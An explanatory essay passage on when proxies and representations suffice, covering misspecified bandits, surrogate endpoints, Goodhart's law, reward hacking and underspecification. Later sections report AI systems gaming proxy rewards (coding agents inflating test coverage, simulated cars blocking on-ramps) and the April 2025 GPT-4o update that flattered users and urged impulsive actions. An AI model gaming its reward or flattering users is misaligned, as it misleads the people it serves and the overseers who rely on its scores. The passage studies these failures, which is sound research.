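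The method works only if people's inclinations depend on the omitted factors. If gamblers chose by tossing a coin, asking what they were inclined to choose would reveal nothing about those factors. The system must also be free to overrule people. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) points out that overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical, and proposes learning from records of whether patients complied with their assigned treatment.

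### Models of the wrong shape

The casino algorithms lacked a feature, but a learner can also fail because its model can't make proper use of the information it has. Researchers have studied this case most closely in linear bandits. A linear bandit predicts each option's reward as a weighted sum of the option's features, so trying one option gives information about the others. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) quantify the benefit in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*. With N options, d features and T rounds, a linear bandit's regret grows roughly as d√T, whereas a bandit that ignores features has regret of about √(NT). The linear bandit's regret is therefore lower if N is larger than d². For both bandits, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

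If the linear formula is wrong, the model is misspecified and regret can grow linearly, so the learner keeps losing about the same amount in every round. Suppose the model has a single feature, equal to 1 for option A and 2 for option B, so it predicts that B's reward is exactly twice A's. In fact, A loses 1 per round on average and B loses 0.5. Data from A alone give the feature a weight of −1, data from B alone give −0.25, and any mixture gives something in between. Because the weight is always negative, the model always predicts that B loses twice as much as A, and the learner keeps choosing A and loses an extra 0.5 per round.

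Exploration doesn't help here, because extra trials of B only move the weight towards −0.25. A plain bandit, which keeps a separate average for each option, would soon switch to B. Ghosh and colleagues prove that OFUL, a leading linear bandit algorithm, has linear regret on a problem of this kind.

Yet a badly wrong model can be harmless because, as with completeness, what matters is which action looks best. In an example from Banerjee and Gopalan, the feature is 3 for the first option and 1 for the second, and the true rewards are 20 and 18. Whatever mixture of data the learner collects, the fitted weight lies between 6.7 and 18, so the first option always looks three times as good as the second. The best-fitting line misses the true rewards by 8.5, more than four times the difference between them, but the learner still chooses correctly every time. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that ε-greedy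 and a linear version of UCB have regret of order √T whenever the best option has the highest predicted reward under every possible mixture of data.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of order d√T on all linear problems must have linear regret on some problem in which a single option departs from the formula. The proof starts with a linear problem that has about √T options. To keep its regret low, the algorithm can spend only about d√T rounds on inferior options, so it tries at least one of them a number of times that doesn't grow with T. If the problem is changed to make that option the best, so few trials do little to change the algorithm's behavior, and there is a fixed chance that it misses the best option in almost every round, however long it runs.

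*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) lists several guarantees for models whose predictions are wrong by at most ε. These guarantees contain a term that grows as ε√d × T, so the loss per round need not vanish. The paper obtains better guarantees by assuming that a prediction's error is small relative to how far the option falls short of the best one. This assumption allows large errors only for clearly inferior options.

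A learner can sometimes test for misspecification. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm tries d + 1 options k times each, fits the weights to d of them, and predicts the reward of the remaining one. If the prediction agrees with the measured reward within the margins of error, the algorithm continues as a linear bandit. Otherwise it ignores the features and uses UCB.

The test for linear fit was tried on search ratings from Yahoo, grouped into 500 options with 50 features. A linear model didn't fit these data well. With 70 trials per option, the test correctly rejected the linear model, using 3,570 rounds. With 10 trials per option, it accepted the model, and high regret followed.

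The test also tends to miss an isolated exception. With 1,000 options and 20 features, a random sample of 21 options has only a 2.1% chance of including the one that departs from the formula. Later algorithms, such as the one in *Proportional Response* (2023), repeat a misspecification test as data come in. Others adapt to an unknown degree of misspecification without an explicit test, but their guarantees still include a linear term, according to *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification* (2021).

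### Whether every representation is incomplete

Zobel and colleagues' first premise is that representations of people are never complete. This is true of descriptions in general, but a representation can still be complete for its task. For example, the gambler's inclination leaves out nearly everything about the gambler, but it is all anyone needs to choose between M1 and M2.

Completeness is easier to achieve when there are few actions. Suppose the casino adds a third machine that pays drunk gamblers 60% of the time and sober ones never. Half of the gamblers with each inclination are drunk, so the new machine pays 30% of the time on average, and a learner given only the inclination would not use it. Someone who could see which gamblers were drunk would send them to the new machine and raise the overall win rate from 45% to 55%. Inclination was therefore a complete representation with two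 machines but is incomplete with three.

The premise is therefore much more plausible for a home page that chooses among thousands of films than for a choice between two machines. Even for the home page, the gap may do users little harm. A performance claim needs only a representation that is complete enough. To refute the claim on this ground, Zobel and colleagues would also need to show that the omissions harm users a lot, and the amount of harm varies from system to system.

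### Noticing that something is missing

The third premise of Zobel and colleagues is that a system can't discover such failures itself. But a system can notice a gap it can't repair if it finds that none of its explanations fits the data well.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a robot arm that does this. The robot carries a cup to a table and infers from a person's demonstration how the person wants it done. It considers different weightings θ of three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Each weighting assigns a cost to every possible path, and the robot's model of the person is

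P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the path under θ)

The number β measures how closely the person's movements follow the weighting θ. If β is 0, all paths are equally likely; if it is large, the person almost always takes a path close to the best one under that weighting. Earlier methods fix β in advance, so they treat every demonstration as evidence for some weighting. Bobu and colleagues estimate β together with θ. If the likely values of β are low for every θ, no weighting explains the demonstration, and the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the demonstration.

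Twelve people demonstrated how to keep the cup away from the laptop, and ten of the demonstrations produced a high β for the correct weighting. When people instead demonstrated keeping the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the features described, β was low for every weighting.

In another study, twelve different people pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. When the correction concerned something outside the robot's features, estimating β brought the robot's path significantly closer to the one people were trying to teach than using a fixed β did. When the features covered the correction, the two methods didn't differ significantly. Estimating β still didn't let the robot learn the missing preference, and people didn't rate the two methods significantly differently on whether the robot did the task as they wanted.

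The robot is a counterexample to the claim that gaps can never be discovered automatically. It could detect the gap because it had a model of how people would move if they cared about something it could represent. The film server only counted clicks, so no pattern of clicks could contradict its assumptions.

The method can also fail. In demonstrations from a different starting position, some people who were protecting their bodies also happened to move the cup away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with a high β that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow with more expressive models, which can fit some explanation to almost any single demonstration. It would then take varied demonstrations to show that no single explanation fits them all.

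A representation can also seem incomplete when it isn't. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the ideal path by the robot's measure went straight down. The robot's features therefore seemed to explain single demonstrations poorly, even though they included distance from the table. The robot found the right weighting once it had all twelve demonstrations.

Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, propose a procedure for telling apart the possible causes of an unexplained pattern. It starts from errors that recur in a particular subgroup, context or period. In one of their examples, a classifier is right 95% of the time but keeps making errors in the same small subgroup after retraining. The labels for that subgroup may be unreliable, its data may differ from the training data, an unmeasured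 factor may matter, or the representation may merge cases that it should keep apart.

The next step is a probe, an observation for which the competing explanations predict different results. For the classifier, investigators could verify the labels, measure the suspected factor, and test an enriched representation on the same subgroup. In another example, errors rise after someone replaces a sensor and disappear after recalibration, so the representation was not at fault. When the available data can't distinguish between the explanations, the procedure returns "non-determined".

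Similarly, Raynal and colleagues argue that before concluding that a process depends on its past, investigators should add relevant facts about the present, such as "series in progress", and check whether the past still improves the predictions.

The paper reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether the procedure finds more gaps than ordinary model checking. It proposes a benchmark that would include cases with nothing wrong, to measure how often the procedure raises false alarms.

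The casino's gap can also be detected, but only by comparing data from gamblers who chose for themselves with data from gamblers assigned at random. If the gamblers' choices had nothing to do with the odds, both groups would win equally often. The gamblers who chose for themselves win half as often, so some unrecorded factor must affect both the choice and the result.

### Gaps that leave no trace

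There are gaps that none of these methods can detect. An honest casino, where both machines pay everyone 30% of the time, can produce the same records as the casino above. Suppose a bandit algorithm assigns each new gambler to a machine and records only the machine and the result. In both casinos, the records show wins on 30% of plays and no further pattern. Any test on these records is therefore equally likely to report a gap in either casino, however many plays it covers and however the algorithm explores. Yet only in the first casino is there an unrecorded fact that would help, and using it would add 15 wins per 100 plays.

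Zobel and colleagues are right that the failure can't be discovered from this record, but a slightly richer one would expose the gap. It could include the gamblers' inclinations, or results from some gamblers who chose their own machines. It could also include repeated plays. If each gambler played the assigned machine twice while the lights and the gambler's sobriety stayed the same, the chance of winning the second play after winning the first would be about 38%, compared with 30% in the honest casino.

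An omitted factor cannot be detected from the recorded data if the data would follow the same pattern without it, under every action the system takes. This can happen when the factor is drawn anew each time, as in the casino, or when it always coincides with a recorded feature, as it would if everyone who protected their body also avoided the laptop. An exceptional option that the learner never tries is also undetectable, as is a property that affects viewers' satisfaction but not their clicks, if the service records only clicks.

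The record isn't enough to determine how much such a gap lowers the win rate. If two machines each pay out 30% of the time under random assignment, perfect knowledge of the circumstances might leave the win rate at 30%, or might raise it to as much as 60% if the two machines never paid out in the same circumstances. The bandit's data are consistent with both extremes and everything in between. They can support the claim that neither machine is better on average, but not the claim that no better way of choosing exists.

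## What makes a proxy sufficient, and what training on it does

A recommender whose features leave out nothing important can still fail its users if it maximises the wrong quantity. Medical researchers face this problem when they want to know whether a drug prevents deaths but can't wait years for the answer. They instead measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, that responds sooner. Much of the theory of sufficient proxies comes from their attempts to work out when this substitution is safe.

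### Prentice's criterion

Early definitions of a surrogate endpoint mainly required a close relationship with the true endpoint. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed a stricter definition, under which a test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint.

Prentice turned this definition into conditions that researchers can compare with data. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome. Leaving aside the timing of events, which Prentice also models, the two main conditions are

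P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S) and P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

The equation is the condition for a sufficient proxy, with treatments in place of system versions. The inequality means the surrogate carries some information about the outcome.

The modern form also includes covariates X, facts recorded before treatment, such as age. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) requires Y to be independent of T given S and X. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) applies a slightly weaker version to A/B tests, requiring only that the average of Y given S and X not depend on T. For the film service, T is the version of the ranking, S is clicks, Y is satisfaction, and X is whatever the service knew about the viewer beforehand.

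A surrogate can be valid for some treatments and invalid for others. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, clicks might be a sufficient proxy for comparing two page layouts but not for comparing two ways of choosing thumbnails.

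The criterion is hard to meet. Prentice considers using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer instead of deaths to compare screening programmes. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that other breast cancers carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they had screening. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

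### A ranking that raises clicks and lowers satisfaction

Suppose viewers report their satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, and on every visit

satisfaction = 0.3 + 0.1 × clicks − 0.08 × T

where T is 0 for the old ranking and 1 for the new one. The old ranking gets 2 clicks per visit on average, so average satisfaction is 0.50. The new ranking gets 2.5.

In the old ranking's records, each extra click goes with 0.1 more satisfaction, so an analyst would predict that the new ranking raises satisfaction by 0.05. But the new ranking favours films with misleading thumbnails, which lowers satisfaction by 0.08 at any number of clicks, a direct effect that does not act through the proxy. The net effect is 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, so average satisfaction falls to 0.47.

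The correlation between clicks and satisfaction is a perfect 1 under either ranking, so it can't alert the analyst to the problem. It measures how clicks and satisfaction vary together across visits under a single ranking, while the analyst wants to know what happens when the ranking changes. Prentice's equation does reveal the problem, because viewers who click twice report satisfaction of 0.50 under the old ranking and 0.42 under the new one. Satisfaction still depends on the ranking once the clicks are known.

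### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* introduced the term surrogate paradox for this kind of reversal. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a case in which regulators approved a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

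VanderWeele (2013) notes in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* that the paradox can occur even when surrogate and outcome are strongly correlated. It can also occur when the surrogate is sufficient, if analysts look only at its average. Suppose satisfaction depends only on clicks, and is 0.2 after no clicks, 0.7 after one and 0.8 after three. Under the old ranking, every viewer clicks once. Under the new one, half the viewers click three times and half don't click at all. Average clicks rise from 1 to 1.5, but average satisfaction falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

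Three conditions together exclude the paradox:

1. Under the old ranking, average satisfaction never falls as the number of clicks rises.
2. For every number c, the share of visits with at least c clicks is no lower under the new ranking.
3. At every number of clicks, viewers are on average at least as satisfied under the new ranking as under the old.

To see why, suppose we assign each visit under the new ranking the average satisfaction of visits with the same number of clicks under the old ranking. By conditions 1 and 2, the average of these assigned values is at least as high as average satisfaction under the old ranking. By condition 3, actual average satisfaction under the new ranking is at least as high as the average of the assigned values. The misleading thumbnails violate condition 3, and the ranking that divides viewers into heavy clickers and non-clickers violates condition 2.

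Condition 3 is weaker than sufficiency, which requires equal satisfaction for every number of clicks. A proxy can therefore be insufficient and still correctly indicate the direction of a change.

*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) points out that researchers can check such conditions only in a study that measured the outcome. To apply the result to a later study that measured only the surrogate, they must assume that the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome has not changed. The paper contrasts two approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because the drug affected blood glucose, and later results showed fewer cardiovascular deaths. It approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because the drug reduced plaque in the brain, but later results showed no benefit to patients, and the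 manufacturer withdrew it.

### Hidden causes of both clicks and satisfaction

One might hope that a proxy is sufficient whenever the new version affects the outcome only through the proxy, which statisticians call full mediation. Chen gives a simple counterexample:

S = T + U and Y = S + U

Here U is a hidden factor unrelated to which version a viewer gets. For the film service, it could be the viewer's free time that evening, with more free time leading to more clicks and higher satisfaction. The version affects satisfaction only by changing clicks. But substituting U = S − T gives Y = 2S − T, so satisfaction still depends on the version once clicks are known.

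A viewer with 3 clicks under the old version, where T is 0, must have free time of 3 and satisfaction of 6. Under the new version, one of the 3 clicks comes from the version itself, so free time is 2 and satisfaction is 5. The new version raises everyone's satisfaction by 1. But in the old version's records, satisfaction is always twice the number of clicks, so an analyst would expect the extra click to raise it by 2.

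A small change to the example reverses the direction of the effect. If Y = 3U − S, each click slightly lowers satisfaction, although people with more free time still click more and are more satisfied. In the old records, satisfaction is again twice the number of clicks, but the new version adds one click and lowers satisfaction by 1.

Assigning versions at random doesn't solve this, because viewers' free time still influences how much they click. Recording free time as a covariate would solve it, since S and U together determine Y in both examples. A missing feature can therefore make a proxy insufficient.

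### Training on the proxy

In the examples so far, an analyst uses clicks to compare two rankings that already exist. Training on clicks instead searches many possible behaviours for the ones that score highest, and some score highly because the proxy overrates them.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a language model that can give three answers. Each answer has a true acceptability and a spurious score for something irrelevant, and the reward is 60% of the former plus 40% of the latter. Suppose that before training the model gives the answers with the following probabilities:

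| Answer | Probability before training | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 1% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

With these probabilities, the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.94. But answer C has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability. A standard form of training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

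| λ | Probability of answer C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.83 |
| 0.03 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.005 | 52% | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate training helps because it mostly replaces answer B with answer A. Stronger training moves probability from A to C because C has a slightly higher reward. The average reward rises at every step, so a developer who monitors only the reward can't tell when the model starts getting worse.

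Optimising some proxies lowers the true reward from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies whose largest errors are the same size. One overrates outputs that are rare before training, and as optimisation strengthens, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls. The other overrates an output that is already common, and the true reward falls immediately.

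### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which goes back to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives examples from coding for the first three.

In the regressional form, a high score is partly due to error. Suppose the target outcome and the proxy's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. A version that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better than average on the target outcome. Choosing the highest-scoring version is still sensible, but the expected gain is half of its lead in score.

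The extremal form occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails at very high ones. Test coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, is usually higher when the work is careful. But an agent that maximises coverage may write tests that run every line without checking anything.

In the causal form, the proxy is a symptom of the outcome. For example, careful programmers tend to write unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, but adding tests doesn't make the program correct.

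The adversarial form involves other people with their own goals. If film studios learn that clicks determine a film's place on the home page, they have a reason to design misleading thumbnails.

More accurate measurement reduces regressional error, but it doesn't turn a symptom into a cause or stop studios from gaming the ranking.

### How often large errors occur

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak if optimising a proxy too hard is useless for the real goal and strong if it is harmful. They prove that the result depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur.

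If the goal G and the score M are jointly normal with averages of zero, then

average of G when M = m: (Cov(G, M) / Var(M)) × m

so any positive correlation is enough for the goal to keep rising with the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the correlation between G and M among cases above a threshold nevertheless falls towards zero as the threshold rises. They call this benign. An engineer who finds no correlation among the best-scoring versions might conclude that optimisation has stopped helping, even though it still is.

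The result is very different if huge errors are much more common than huge gains in the goal. An extremely high score then almost always comes from a huge error. If the errors are independent of the goal, extra optimisation eventually becomes useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. For one choice of parameters, doubling an already high score threshold reduces the average goal value above it to about an eighth of its previous value.

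In this last case, the errors can be so small most of the time that score and goal correlate almost perfectly overall. A correlation from ordinary data therefore can't establish that strong optimisation is safe, because safety depends on cases so rare that the data may contain none of them.

### Rewards that omit what people value

People often value several things at once, and a reward may mention only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions, optimising such a reward eventually makes people worse off, by any amount one cares to name. Their theorem assumes the following:

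- People value L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The reward mentions fewer than L of them and rises with each one it mentions.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- The reward never changes, and the system pushes it as high as it can go.
- For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach this level form a closed and bounded set.
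- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The condition about closed and bounded sets means that no trade between attributes can go on forever without making people much worse off. It typically holds if each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, as there is more of it. It fails if utility is the sum of two attributes and the budget limits the same sum to 10, because a system could then keep exchanging one attribute for the other forever without making anyone worse off.

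Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, utility starts at 16. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. As the system raises these two together and lowers the others, utility first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at 0.

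If no attribute can go below 0, the loss stops at about 2 points. The theorem's unlimited losses require an omitted attribute that can fall much further. This kind of loss is probably limited for a home page that only chooses among existing films, but the theorem still explains why early gains from a proxy can turn into losses.

One remedy is to make the system hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. With a suitable reward, any gain in the reward is then a real gain. But the system needs information about those attributes, and the restriction may leave no room for improvement. In the example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units, so revenue and engagement can't both rise above 1.

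The other remedy is to keep changing the reward. At each step, people choose the attributes that currently offer the most extra utility per unit of resources and let the system improve them a little. In the example, they would begin with revenue and engagement and stop when all four attributes reach 5, which is the best possible state. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People must also be able to tell how much each attribute matters, including well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely hard to measure.

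### Guarantees for correlated proxies

Requiring a proxy that no amount of optimisation can exploit is too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) cites an earlier result that such a proxy must be equivalent to the true reward apart from its scale. The paper instead examines how far optimisation can safely go when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base system, such as the version now in use.

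Let r be this correlation, and measure gains over the base system in standard deviations of each reward under that system. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

χ² measures how much the system's behaviour has changed. It is the sum, over each thing the system can do, of the squared change in its frequency divided by its old frequency.

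Suppose r is 0.8 and a new ranking raises the proxy by 0.5 standard deviations. If it does this by showing one half of the catalogue 80% of the time instead of 50%, with the mix inside each half unchanged, χ² is 0.36. The true reward must then rise by at least (0.5 − 0.36)/0.8 = 0.175 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain comes from a group of films that used to fill 1% of places and now fills 10%, χ² is about 0.82. The lower bound is then slightly negative, so the theorem no longer rules out a fall in the true reward. This shift is smaller in percentage points, but the films were rare before, so the original correlation gives little information about them.

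The theorem doesn't apply to behaviour the base system never shows. The correlation doesn't limit how bad such behaviour can be, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also shows.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty on χ² in several simulations. In one, self-driving cars got a reward for average speed and learned to block the on-ramps, which let the highway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands.

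| Task | Base system | Trained on proxy alone | Best result with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty prevented the losses in all four tasks, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only a small part of the possible gain. These results are also for whichever of several penalty strengths gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way.

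For chatbots, the proxy is often a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on what such a proxy can achieve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of answers' true quality, K is the allowed departure from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may exploit the proxy's errors. More data helps slowly. With p at 1%, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the part of the limit that depends on data by only about 12%. The formula closely fitted the experiments, though a large reward model replaced human judges in them.

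*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a very general model. A sufficiently capable system that maximises an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information. But under suitable conditions, some imperfect reward improves outcomes if the system's capabilities are sufficiently constrained.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

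In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also suspects that the model's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases. The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the causes.

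Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide between the testers' impressions and the evaluation and A/B test results, and it released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use and internal signals, including user feedback, had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

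Users' approval was wrongly treated as a sufficient proxy for how well the model served them. If a model wins approval partly through flattery, a thumbs-up is weaker evidence of a good answer than before. The A/B tests couldn't correct this, because they also relied on ratings, preferences and usage patterns. The testers noticed something because they looked at the answers themselves. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block releases over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

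### When an imperfect proxy ranks systems correctly

Defenders of proxies can reply that developers often need to know only which of two versions is better. A proxy may rank the versions correctly even when its scores are wrong, just as the ImageNet models kept their order on a new test set while their scores fell.

The difference in the target outcome between two versions is the difference the proxy predicts plus the difference in effects that bypass the proxy. The proxy therefore orders the versions correctly unless the second difference is larger than the first and opposite in sign. With the misleading thumbnails, the bypassing effect of −0.08 outweighed the predicted gain of 0.05. If that effect had been −0.02, the real gain would have been 0.03, and choosing by clicks would have selected the better ranking even though clicks are an insufficient proxy.

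The proxy doesn't have to predict individual outcomes well. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, distinguish individual-level surrogates, which are associated with the outcome from person to person, from trial-level surrogates. With a trial-level surrogate, a treatment's average effect on the surrogate predicts the treatment's average effect on the outcome across many trials. Clicks may predict one viewer's satisfaction poorly because it depends mostly on mood. But moods average out over a million randomly assigned viewers, and the service may find that rankings that got more clicks also left viewers more satisfied on average.

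Evidence of this kind can provide a safety margin. Suppose that in many earlier A/B tests that also measured satisfaction, the effect on satisfaction that bypassed clicks never exceeded 0.02 points in either direction. At 0.1 points of satisfaction per click, a new ranking would need at least 0.2 more clicks per visit before the service could expect satisfaction not to fall. Hsiao and colleagues describe a similar quantity in medicine, the surrogate threshold effect, which researchers can estimate only if they have several earlier studies.

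The margin applies only to new versions that resemble the earlier ones. It may hold for rankings that engineers design for other reasons and then compare by clicks. But if the service trains a ranking on clicks, or tries thousands of variants and keeps the one with the most clicks, it is more likely to get a ranking that draws clicks through something like misleading thumbnails. Thumbs-up ratings may likewise have ranked earlier versions of GPT-4o correctly, but those comparisons would not have shown how a model behaves once the ratings are part of its reward.

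## A training procedure can return many different models

A developer may have every relevant feature and a sufficient proxy and still get a model that fails in use. Many models often fit the training data equally well, and chance can affect which one training returns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similarly good held-out scores. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those that training enforces.

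Underspecification is different from an incomplete representation. The film server had no label for Spanish, Mexican and Colombian films, so it could not represent what its user liked. In an underspecified problem, a good model may be available, but the data are not enough to identify it.

D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which a flawed model gets the best held-out score. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so any model trained for accuracy would learn to use them, and retraining would reproduce the flaw. Under underspecification, retraining may produce a model without the flaw, or one with a different flaw.

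### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −β × (I/N) × S

dI/dt = β × (I/N) × S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the transmission rate, the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately.

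Consider two diseases with the same early growth:

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | 0.3 per day | 0.7 per day |
| Infectious period D | 10 days | 2 days |
| Early growth, β − 1/D | 0.2 per day | 0.2 per day |
| Share still susceptible at the peak | 33% | 71% |
| Share infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |
| Share ever infected | 94% | 51% |

If 10 people in a city of a million are infected at the start, about 550 are infected after 20 days with either disease. The epidemics diverge later because the number of infected people stops growing once the susceptible share falls to 1/(βD), which happens much sooner with disease B. The infected share at that point is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD. The city would need beds for a peak of 300,000 simultaneous infections with disease A and 45,000 with disease B.

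In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the equations were exactly right and the program only had to find β and D, but the values it found depended on the starting value of D. More counts from the same early weeks would hardly help, but outside evidence would. If studies of patients showed that people stay infectious for 10 days, β would have to be 0.3. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists who advise governments use such evidence to constrain their models.

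### Retraining with only the random seed changed

Nobody can list all the equally good versions of a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled some. Training such a network involves chance, because a program sets the initial weights and the order of the data at random. The random seed is the number that determines these random choices. In most of their experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained a model several times with different seeds and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. They then compared the models on stress tests, which examine behaviour that ordinary held-out scores don't measure. They used three types:

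- A stratified test scores a model separately on subgroups, such as patients with different skin types.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as images from a new type of camera.
- A contrastive test changes individual inputs and compares the outputs. For example, it might replace "a man" with "a woman" in a sentence and check whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't.

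Small test sets also produce uneven scores, so a wide spread of scores on a stress test is not enough to show underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues also examined whether held-out scores predicted stress test results and whether the models differed systematically.

The largest image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each trained on ImageNet. It also used 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images, repeating only the final training stage, called fine-tuning, for each copy. The shifted tests used corrupted copies of ImageNet photographs and a separate collection, ObjectNet, that shows familiar objects in varied settings. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation between models in percentage points.

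| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.11 | 86.2% | 0.09 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

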